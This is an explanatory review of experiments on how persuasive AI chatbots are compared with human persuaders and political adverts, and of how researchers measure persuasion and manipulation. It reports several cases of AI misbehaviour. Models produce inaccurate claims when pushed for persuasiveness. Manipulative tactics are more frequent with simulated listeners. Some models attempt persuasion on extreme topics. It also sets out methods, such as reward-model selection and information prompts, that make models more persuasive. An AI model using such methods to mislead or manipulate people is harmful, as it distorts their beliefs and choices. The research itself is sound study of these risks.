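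**Uneven dropout.** Suppose the rent control chatbot has no effect but annoys 100 of its 1,000 participants into quitting. If those 100 would have averaged 35 and the whole group would have averaged 50, the remaining 900 average 51.7. The trial would then show an effect of 1.7 percentage points that does not exist. The warning sign is a different dropout rate in each group, which occurred in two of the four studies that compared AI with human persuaders. The team checked its results with Lee bounds, which remove the surplus people from the group that kept more of its members, first by dropping the highest scorers and then by dropping the lowest instead. The AI's advantage stayed above zero in both cases. The simpler check in the 2025 trial was to assume that everyone who left had kept their starting view.

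Participants who already agree strongly have little room to move, since someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points. Splitting the results by starting view shows whether this matters. In the trial against human persuaders, the AI's lead was 8.7 percentage points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 among those at the 75th. The researchers think limited room may explain part of this gap.

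Survey trials pay participants in both groups, so comparing the groups can't reveal how much the result depends on paid attention. Hackenburg's teams raise this problem in all three of their papers. Researchers can measure how much it matters by running a trial in which people can ignore the chatbot and reporting the intention-to-treat effect.

Akbulut and colleagues ran their experiments in the UK, the US and India. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a result from the UK alone may be a poor guide to India.

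### Persuading simulated people

Human trials are slow and expensive, so developers often have one model try to persuade a second model that plays a person. Thousands of these conversations can run overnight, and no real person is left with a false belief. The method is useful only if the simulated people change their minds as real people do.

Language models only partly reproduce how people update their beliefs. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) had 391 British participants read Reddit comments on three topics, then used six models to simulate each participant. When the models were given the person's real starting view, five of the six had no clear overall lean in either direction. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in that test, and the guesses about individuals were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90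 of a step on a five-step scale. The participants usually kept their opinion and occasionally changed it a lot, whereas the models made small changes more often. Without the real starting views, the simulations failed. Adding details about each participant's background and personality did not consistently help.

A model that stands in for a person may also respond to different features of an argument than people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people mark replies that changed their opinion. The researchers paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts and asked eight models, playing the original poster, whether each reply would change the poster's mind. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Replies with new material were more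 likely to convince people, but the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. A developer who tuned a chatbot to persuade these simulated people could make it better at persuading models rather than people.

Moore and colleagues compared several simulators and found that the choice of simulator can change which persuader looks best. They also built a simulated person with an explicit set of linked beliefs that each message updates. A language model rated it 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for an ordinary model playing a person. That is promising, but the score measures only how human the behaviour looked to a model.

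Simulated listeners can also change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated people than in those with real participants. In everyday advice conversations, Shen and colleagues found that models' predictions of belief change had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual changes, and some models consistently predicted too much or too little change. That accuracy may be enough to discard weak prompts before a human trial, but it isn't enough to estimate how many percentage points a chatbot would move voters.

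### Counting attempts

Another cheap test measures whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which instructs a model to argue for one of 600 statements, ranging from harmless opinions to incitement to violence. A second model plays a person who disagrees. A third model labels each of the persuader's messages as an attempt or not, and a separate check identifies refusals.

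The team counts attempts to persuade rather than successes because an argument that fails with one listener may work on another, and because a simulated listener is a poor judge of success. The third model's labels are fairly reliable. They matched the majority of three human raters on 84% of messages, and on 77% for the most harmful topics. But when the third model rated how hard a model was trying on a 100-point scale, its ratings were close to chance, so the test records only whether the model tried.

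An attempt rate shows whether a model's safeguards stop it from arguing for something when told to, but not whether the argument would convince anyone or whether the model would start persuading without an instruction. Kowal's team calls the rate a measure of propensity, but it counts honest arguments as well as deceptive ones, so it cannot show how often a model manipulates.

How often a model attempts persuasion also depends on the set-up. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the most harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did. Removing two sentences from the prompt lowered Gemini's rate to 75%. Its rate was about 90% on a low reasoning setting, where the model does less intermediate work before it answers, and about 25% on a high one. A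 single figure for Gemini 3 Pro would hide that difference. Researchers still have to rely on tests of attempts for topics such as recruitment to terrorism, because they cannot ethically run a human trial to measure whether the persuasion succeeds.

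## How persuasive models are compared with people and political advertising

Until 2025, experiments suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that directly compared language models with human persuaders. On average, the models did better by 0.02 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), which is half a point on a scale with an SD of 25, like the one in the invented trial.

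The results behind that average varied widely, and roughly three-quarters of the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, which gave the model no chance to answer an objection. Models appeared to do better in live conversation, by about half a standard deviation, once the researchers controlled for the model and the topic. But the researchers urge considerable caution about that analysis, which had only 12 data points and also ranked GPT-3 models above GPT-4 models.

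### A contest with expert persuaders

Newer models are clearly more persuasive than people in live conversation. The most thorough evidence is the trial against expert humans that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, and the team registered its analysis plans before collecting the data.

In the first three experiments, participants each rated a UK policy position and then exchanged typed messages with a partner, for a median of 14 minutes. The partner was a human persuader, an AI system told to argue using information or, in the control group, an AI that chatted about a non-political topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

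Earlier studies had mostly compared AI with online survey workers, who may not be good at persuading or have much reason to try. The team started with 132 such workers as a baseline, paying them £12 an hour and offering £10 to the top tenth. The AI moved participants 8.2 percentage points further than these workers did.

To find more talented amateurs, the team held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed across 9,475 conversations, then invited roughly the top tenth. These 87 people earned £24 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also earned a bonus for each conversation in proportion to their persuasive effect, with £15 for matching the AI's. The average bonus was about £8. The AI outperformed this group by 5.6 percentage points.

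The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the experiment's policy positions by vote, picking those they expected to argue best. They had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research, some practice conversations and the same kinds of bonus. The AI still beat them by 4.6 percentage points. It beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 percentage points, although they earned £140 an hour and had a median of about 10,000 career conversations.

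No individual was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI either. Of the team's 318 individual estimates, the highest, for a debater, was 4 percentage points below the AI. These estimates are rough because each person held only about 8 to 25 conversations. The statistical method also pulls each estimate toward the average for that person's group. Without that adjustment, three people were significantly more persuasive than the AI, but chance alone would produce about 16 such results.

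Of the participants who initially disagreed with the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with the human groups.

The format did not suit the human persuaders perfectly. Canvassers usually talk to people in person, but here they had to type. The platform disabled copying and pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, so they couldn't use prepared answers as a real campaign might. All the persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. Ruth might listen more to a neighbour she trusts than to a debating champion or a chatbot, but the trial did not test that.

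### Slowing the AI down

After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the other person, and what the AI would have said at any point.

The coached debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. The AI's lead was 6.0 pp before coaching and 4.1 pp after. The 6.0 pp figure is higher than the 4.6 pp above because it compares the debaters only with AI conversations from the same experiment, while the 4.6 pp figure uses the AI's results from all three experiments.

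Limiting the AI's speed and message length reduced its advantage over the human debaters more than coaching the debaters did. The AI's messages normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. In some conversations in the second experiment, the team limited the AI to messages of about 55 words, sent after a delay of about 92 seconds. The limited AI tied with the coached debaters (difference 0.0 pp, interval −1.7 to 1.6). People stayed in these conversations for as many turns as before, so early exits don't explain why the AI became less persuasive.

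The AI's lead seems to come mostly from how much it can say. Slowing the AI cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants felt the partner had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05). An AI that persuades by making many claims would therefore be about as persuasive if many of them were wrong.

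The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show why claims help persuade people. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument a particular person finds convincing. People may also treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The tie explains the AI's advantage, but chatbots keep that advantage in practice because nobody has to slow them down.

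The advantage could shrink in other media. A reply of 294 words takes about two minutes to say aloud, so an AI on the phone could not deliver information as fast as it can in text. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people had live phone conversations with AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. The researchers randomly gave each agent a male-sounding or female-sounding voice and kept the instructions the same. The voice made no overall difference, but female-sounding agents were less persuasive when they took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. The experiment compared only AI voices, so it doesn't show whether an AI caller would be more persuasive than a human one.

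### Donations and petitions

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the AI could also persuade people to donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a UK firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children over seven years, and compared them with Claude Opus 4.6. After the conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. The sums were small, but the donations were real money, and the canvassers' firm knew the cause well.

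The petition experiments mentioned earlier had no human persuaders and compared persuasive AI conversations only with a neutral chat. Among 14,779 UK adults, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. They also reviewed other petition experiments and found that these effects matched or exceeded many of those from face-to-face canvassing and direct messaging. But the experiments they reviewed differed widely, so this is much weaker evidence than a single trial comparing AI with human persuaders.

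The petition results also suggest that the number of claims the AI made does not fully explain its success. In the second study, the strategy of giving information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at producing signatures, with an effect of 16.2 percentage points. A strategy that let the model combine several approaches had an effect of 23.7 points. The donation experiment did not include a slowed AI, so it is unclear whether the model also outperformed the canvassers there because of its faster, longer replies.

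### Political advertising

The best direct comparison with an advert comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested four models on US participants in August 2025. Instead of using a chatbot, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. The video raised the share of participants who supported this policy by 13.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated video. The chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average.

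The researchers had planned the same test for the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the advert with a blank page. They instead used an estimate from their earlier study, adjusted to fit the new participants. This comparison put the advert's effect at 5.9 percentage points and the chatbots' at 13.6. The tuition result deserves more weight because participants were randomly assigned to the advert or a chatbot.

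The earlier study, which had a similar set-up but used an older Claude model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. This makes it more plausible that newer models partly explain the change since 2025. But the participants changed as well as the models, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

A chatbot also gets more of a person's attention than an advert does. The typical conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot. The results show that a conversation persuades more per person than a short video, but not that it persuades more per minute.

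In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates before national elections in the US, Canada and Poland. The US experiment had about 2,300 participants. According to Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Sway Voters More Than Campaign Ads*, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved potential Trump voters about four times as much as typical adverts do, and the effects in Canada and Poland were larger.

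According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the study, political adverts shift votes by less than one point. An effect four times as large is therefore still only a few points. The chatbots were better at winning over opponents than at mobilising people who already supported the candidate. In a further experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure, the effect reached double digits on a 0–100 scale, possibly because people hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about a ballot measure. If so, Ruth's vote on rent control would be easier to influence than her vote for president.

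Lin's team took its figures for adverts from earlier experiments, and Chen and colleagues object that those experiments used different people and settings. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Chen and colleagues' own minimum wage comparison, and their adjustment corrects only for differences they had measured. Participants in the election study also knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). That could have made them wary, or helped them guess which answer the researchers hoped for.

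Chatbots' cost advantage over traditional campaigning is smaller than their advantage in persuasiveness. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate from the earlier study by Chen's team that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Those figures include the cost of reaching people. Generating the text costs very little, so most of the cost is getting a voter's attention, which a campaign has to pay for whether it uses a chatbot or an advert. A saving of a quarter or more would still interest campaigns, which spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in the 2024 US election cycle, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*.

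### Differences between models

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 6,157 people and four of the most capable models then available. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who supported the position it argued for by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The intervals around these averages are wide, about 9 to 29 points for Claude and 6 to 18 for Grok, because the effects varied greatly with the issue and the direction of the argument.

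The evidence that the models really differ is stronger within a single issue. On the minimum wage, Claude's effect was 16.7 percentage points and Grok's was 10.7, each with a standard error of 1.4, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large. A Claude model also came first on both issues in the August experiment.

However, the models' ranking depended on the prompt. When simply asked to persuade, GPT-5 scored 20.4 percentage points and Claude scored 17.4. When told to use information, Claude rose to 20.3 and GPT-5 fell to 11.0. A campaign that tested only one of these prompts could easily choose the model that is less persuasive with the other.

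All four models were more persuasive when arguing for the more liberal position. Claude's effect was 26.2 percentage points in that direction and 11.8 in the other. The chatbots always argued against the participant's own view, so only people who opposed the liberal position heard the case for it. Those people may have been easier to persuade, so the difference doesn't prove that the models are better at making liberal arguments.

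### Correcting false beliefs

A persuasive AI can also make people's beliefs more accurate. *Just the Facts* (2026) pools three experiments with 2,594 people, in which an AI either argued against a conspiracy theory or chatted about something unrelated. Even among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average, the arguments reduced belief in the conspiracy theory by 10.7 points more than the unrelated chat did (interval 8.3 to 13.1). This suggests that the arguments did not work simply because people deferred to AI.

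AI's ability to persuade can also do harm. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories, and in the election study the chatbots' factual claims were often wrong. Chatbots arguing for the right were more prone to such errors than those arguing for the left, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. David Rand, who worked on the study, said that a chatbot that has to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of accurate ones.

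### Putting the numbers side by side

The table lists the main results with the group that each one uses for comparison.

| Source | Persuader | Comparison group | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hölbling and colleagues | AI, often a single message | Human persuaders | Mixed | 0.02 SD |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert trial | AI chat | Neutral AI chat | Average agreement | About 13 pp |
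| Same trial | AI chat | Random laypeople | Average agreement | 8.2 pp |
| Same trial | AI chat | Tournament-selected laypeople | Average agreement | 5.6 pp |
| Same trial | AI chat | Elite debaters | Average agreement | 4.6 pp |
| Same trial | AI chat | Professional canvassers | Average agreement | 5.9 pp |
| Same trial | Slowed AI chat | Coached debaters | Average agreement | 0.0 pp |
| Same trial | AI chat | Professional canvassers | Share of £1 donated | 14.7 pp |
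| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | AI chat | Neutral AI chat | Share who signed | 12.8 and 19.7 pp |
| Chen and colleagues, tuition | AI chat | Unrelated video | Share in support | 20.3 pp |
| Same experiment | AI chat | Campaign-style advert | Share in support | 6.8 pp |
| Lin and colleagues, US | AI chat for Harris | Adverts in earlier experiments | Candidate preference | About 4 times as large |
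| *Just the Facts*, people with low trust in AI | AI chat | Unrelated AI chat | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 10.7 points |

These effects cannot be ranked because their sizes depend on the control group. The same AI had an effect of 13 percentage points compared with a neutral chat and 4.6 points compared with elite debaters. The second figure is smaller only because the debaters themselves moved people 8.3 points.

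Results from different trials also can't be subtracted to compare debaters with adverts. The chatbots beat an advert by 6.8 percentage points in one trial and debaters by 4.6 in another, but the 2.2-point difference has no meaning. The first figure is a change in the share of Americans who support one policy, and the second is a change in British people's average agreement across ten policies. No trial randomly assigned some people to a debater and others to an advert.

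The 2025 British trial of 19 models found an effect of about 10 percentage points, and the expert trial found about 13. This difference does not establish that models are becoming more persuasive. Newer models may explain some of it, but debaters in the expert trial chose positions they expected to argue well, and those positions may have been easier for the AI to argue too.

### How long the effects last

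After five to ten months, the AI's effect in the expert trial had shrunk to 1.9 pp. Among the 2,782 people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still 1.5 pp ahead (interval 0.5 to 2.4), but this was much smaller than its original lead.

The gap in donations may have disappeared. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, participants received another £1 and could again donate some of it. People who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser (interval −2.2 to 5.0), and neither group differed detectably from the control group.

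More of the effect remains after shorter periods. In the election study by Lin and colleagues, about a third of it remained more than a month later, similar to the 36% to 42% in the 2025 British trial. These studies covered different people and issues, so their results can't be combined to show how the effect fades over time, but in each study most of the effect was gone by the follow-up.

How much this fading matters depends on when the person has to act. Ruth votes in two weeks, so a change of opinion that lasts until then is enough to change her vote. A signature also stays on a petition after the signer loses enthusiasm. But a single conversation would do very little for a campaign that wants to shift public opinion for years. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect or add to it, but the expert trial did not test this. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on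 political views* found little effect in ordinary chatbot use.

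## Finding out what makes a model more persuasive

A campaign that wanted a more persuasive chatbot could pay for a larger model, train one to persuade, write better instructions, or give it information about each voter. Hackenburg and colleagues tested all four methods in a British trial published in December 2025. They had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The trial had 76,977 participants across its three studies, but some people took part in more than one, so the number of different people was 42,357.

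### Separating the four factors

Model size is the hardest factor to isolate, because each company post-trains its models differently and keeps most of the details private. The team therefore took open models, whose weights anyone can download, and gave them all the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. These models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. Differences among them should mostly reflect size, which the team measured by compute, the total amount of calculation used in pretraining. The trial also included commercial models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, but differences between those could come from either size or post-training.

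The researchers randomly assigned the other factors for each conversation. They varied which of the eight persuasion strategies the model used and whether it received personal information about the participant. In the second and third studies, they also varied whether the model used a method designed to make it more persuasive.

### The gain from each factor

Across all the models, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain in persuasion of 1.59 percentage points (interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among the open models with identical post-training, the gain was 1.83 points. Size made a large difference at the bottom of the range. The smallest model moved people by 1.2 points and the largest by 8.7. The team estimates that using ten times the compute of the leading models of early 2025 would add only 1.6 points to an effect of 10.6.

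Among the commercial models, post-training may have mattered more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok 3 (9.1), although both are probably much larger. The August 2024 version shifted them by only 8.6 points. The team assumes the two GPT-4o versions are the same size and differ only in post-training, but it could not see what OpenAI had changed.

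The researchers then tried to make models more persuasive. Training models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations had no detectable effect. Adding a reward model worked better. This second model learns from past conversations to predict which reply will shift a person's opinion most. The persuading model drafts several replies, and the system sends the one with the highest score. The persuading model's weights do not change, so the gain comes from choosing among replies it could already write.

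The most effective of the eight strategies was instructing the model to provide facts and evidence. It had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the participant's moral values did worse than the basic instruction, and so did deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length. Human canvassers may use these methods more skilfully than the models did.

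The table shows the main gains in percentage points.

| Change | Effect before | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more compute than leading models (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.1 |
| Imitating successful conversations, open models | 7.3 | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model, smaller open model only | 5.9 | 3.0 |
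| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Information prompt instead of basic prompt | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The study's best-known figures are gains in persuasiveness of up to 51% from post-training and 27% from prompting. The 51% comes from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which started from a low base. On commercial models the reward model added only about 6%, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that there was little to choose between. The 27% is an average across the trial's models, but GPT-5 became less persuasive with such a prompt in the experiment described earlier, and Chen and colleagues report mixed results for Gemini.

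To estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, Hackenburg's team used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive based on their combination of features. These conversations had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who initially disagreed, their average effect was 26.1 points.

### Whether facts do the persuading

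The team attributes these gains to the number of checkable claims in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.87). With the information prompt, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between the trial's conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

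Only part of this evidence is causal. Participants were randomly assigned to prompts, so the information prompt did cause both the extra claims and the extra persuasion. But a model told to give evidence may also write at greater length or sound more expert, and either could be what persuades people. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but it rests on only eight prompts and has an interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

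The number of claims seems to explain only a small part of the reward model's effect. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models, which at 0.30 points per claim accounts for about 0.35 points of a 2.3-point gain. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as better-chosen claims, unless each claim had a much larger effect in those conversations.

Taking the facts away is a more direct test. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, GPT-4 argued with 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. The standard version lowered their belief by 10.9 points out of 100. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, the drop was 3.8 points. No other change detectably weakened the effect. The other changes included telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presenting the conversation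 as a debate, and telling the model to inform people instead of persuading them, although this last instruction led it to make much less effort to build rapport. The same paper cites similar results from the election study by Lin and colleagues, in which chatbots in Canada and Poland became much less persuasive without factual claims.

This is good evidence that factual argument matters. But the instruction led the model to drop sources, specific details and logical rebuttals all at once, and to tell more stories instead, so the experiment can't show which of the missing parts had made the model more persuasive.

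It also casts doubt on the idea that more facts are always better. One version of the model kept its replies short, which halved the number of words and cut the claims from about 26 to 18 per conversation. Belief fell by 13.8 points, at least as much as with the standard replies. If each claim added 0.30 points to the effect, removing 8.5 of them should have reduced it by about 2.6 points, but the experiment's interval allows for a reduction of 1.5 at most. A claim's effect may differ between conspiracy theories and policy issues. Someone who believes in a conspiracy theory often has a particular reason, and one good answer to it may be more persuasive than ten other facts.

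Several rival explanations remain:

- **Deference to AI.** People might trust a machine to be neutral or well informed. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment in which 955 people argued with an AI that the researchers presented as either an AI tool or a human expert. The change in belief did not differ significantly, so this explanation looks weak.
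- **Length.** Messages with more facts are usually longer. In the later trial against expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words was. Slowing the AI to human speed cut both, so that test can't settle the question.
- **Overload.** Long, fast messages may leave people too little time to think of objections. Opinions formed that way tend to fade sooner, yet in the same trial the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. This counts against overload, though only slightly, because so little of either effect was left.

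In both petition experiments, facts affected opinions more than actions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that in the first, an information prompt raised support almost three times as much as other prompts did, but raised signing only about as much as the others.

Newer models may supply even more facts. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the 2025 trial's persuasion prompt on 60 of its issues and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the original trial. The paper describes the newer model as the most obvious reason, but it did not test the old and new models side by side.

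### The cost in accuracy

In the 2025 trial, the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% of claims did.

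The information prompt lowered that share from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. Using the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. The March 2025 GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the less persuasive August 2024 version.

In the 500 conversations chosen for maximum persuasion, the models made 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate. Across the whole trial, they averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. Someone in one of those 500 conversations would therefore hear about seven inaccurate claims and 16 accurate ones, compared with about one and five in an average conversation.

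Persuasiveness does not always trade off against accuracy. Among the open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Training on successful conversations made models 4.9 points more accurate without changing their persuasiveness.

The evidence suggests that inaccurate claims are a by-product of asking a model for more facts than it can reliably supply, rather than something that helps it persuade people. Although an invented statistic can be more striking than a real one, inaccurate claims did not predict extra persuasion across the trial's conditions once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Telling one model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

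However, inaccuracy doesn't seem to make a model less persuasive. People in the trial against expert persuaders rarely noticed false claims, and their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with accurate ones. A developer who optimises a model only for persuasion therefore gets no signal that its claims are becoming less true. Ruth could come away from such a chatbot believing she had weighed the evidence on rent control, when more than a third of that evidence was wrong.

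### The dispute over personal information

The 0.4-point gain from personal information is much smaller than some earlier studies suggest. Those studies personalised different things and did not all measure the same outcome.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the positive results, in which Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT match the language or content of messages to people's psychological profiles, such as their personality traits or political ideology. People found the matched messages more persuasive and were willing to pay or donate more. However, a message can seem persuasive without changing the reader's opinion, so perceived persuasiveness is a different measure from the one used in the 2025 trial.

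Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, instead gave GPT-4 demographic information about the people it debated. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites their result as an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion and treats the importance of personalisation as settled. Such an increase would raise a 50% success rate to about 64%. But the comparison was with human debaters who had no personal information about their opponents, so the 81.2% combines the benefit of that information with any advantage GPT-4 had without it.

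Studies that compared personalised AI messages with good generic ones have mostly found little difference in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 tailor political messages to each reader's demographic and political profile, and found no clear advantage over untargeted messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar conclusion about controversial issues in the US. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) also notes that, in large studies, personalisation adds little over strong generic prompts.

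The 2025 trial gave its models more information about each participant. They received the participant's starting opinion and a written explanation of it, and some also received nine further details, including age, party and level of trust in AI. No method of using this information increased persuasion by more than one point. But the models without it could still read and respond to what participants typed, so the trial measured how much a profile adds to an ordinary conversation, not the full effect of adapting to a person.

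The contents of the profile probably matter too. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites an argument by Teeny and Matz that tailoring a message to a trait should not help if the trait doesn't matter to the person. Ruth's view of rent control has a great deal to do with her mother's rent and may have nothing to do with her age. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) kept an AI's recommendation and evidence the same but tied its arguments to the user's circumstances. The share of people who reconsidered their decision rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, although they did not rate the AI any more highly.

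Tailoring can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two donation studies. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of them, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A campaign with an inaccurate voter file could therefore lose more from tailoring than it gains.

These results all come from brief encounters, but many chatbots now keep information about their users for months. Akbulut, Breuch and their colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the person. Over time, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent, with no significant difference between the three versions.

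After the first day, people with either personalised version of the chatbot were less willing to take its advice than people with the non-personalised version, by about 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much may put people off. That can't fully explain the result, because the version with memory had no stored information yet. Its instructions to personalise may have changed how it gave advice. Willingness to follow advice then rose in all three groups, and fastest among people whose chatbot had their questionnaire answers.

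This study did not test attempts to change people's minds, so it provides little direct evidence about persuasion. It also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it is hard to be sure that repeated use caused the changes over time. However, the amount people revealed about themselves grew faster with the chatbot that remembered them. This matters for persuasion over longer periods because it would give a persuader more of the relevant detail that a demographic profile lacks.

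### Why limits on model size would not be enough

With the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B moved people by 9.0 points, while GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, moved them by 8.6 in the same study. The Llama model is small enough to run on a laptop, and its developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Kobi Hackenburg said in a University of Oxford statement that very small, widely available models can be made as persuasive as massive proprietary ones.

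A law that restricted only models above a certain size would therefore miss some very persuasive systems. It would still cover the strongest ones in the trial, such as the March 2025 GPT-4o, which reached 12.7 points with a reward model. But a campaign or a foreign government could get most of that persuasive ability from a smaller model, and a prompt asking for facts is easy to write.

The small model relied on a larger one to choose its replies. This reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained through OpenAI's service on more than 56,000 conversations with real people. Someone copying the method would need similar data and a model that can judge replies. The trial did not test whether a small open model could judge them equally well, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain without a commercial model.

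## Testing whether a model manipulates or misleads

Trials that measure changes in belief can show that a chatbot persuaded people, but not whether it used good evidence, invented evidence or guilt. To find that out, researchers also have to examine what the chatbot wrote.

### Counting tactics and measuring effects

A test of manipulation has to measure a model's propensity, meaning how often it uses manipulative tactics whether or not they work, separately from its efficacy. The two correspond roughly to process harm and outcome harm, and a single experiment can measure both:

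1. List the tactics and define each one before the experiment starts.
2. Give the model a side to argue for. In some conversations, also tell it to use the tactics.
3. Give a control group information on the same subject without a chatbot.
4. Label every reply the model wrote. The share of replies containing at least one tactic is its propensity.
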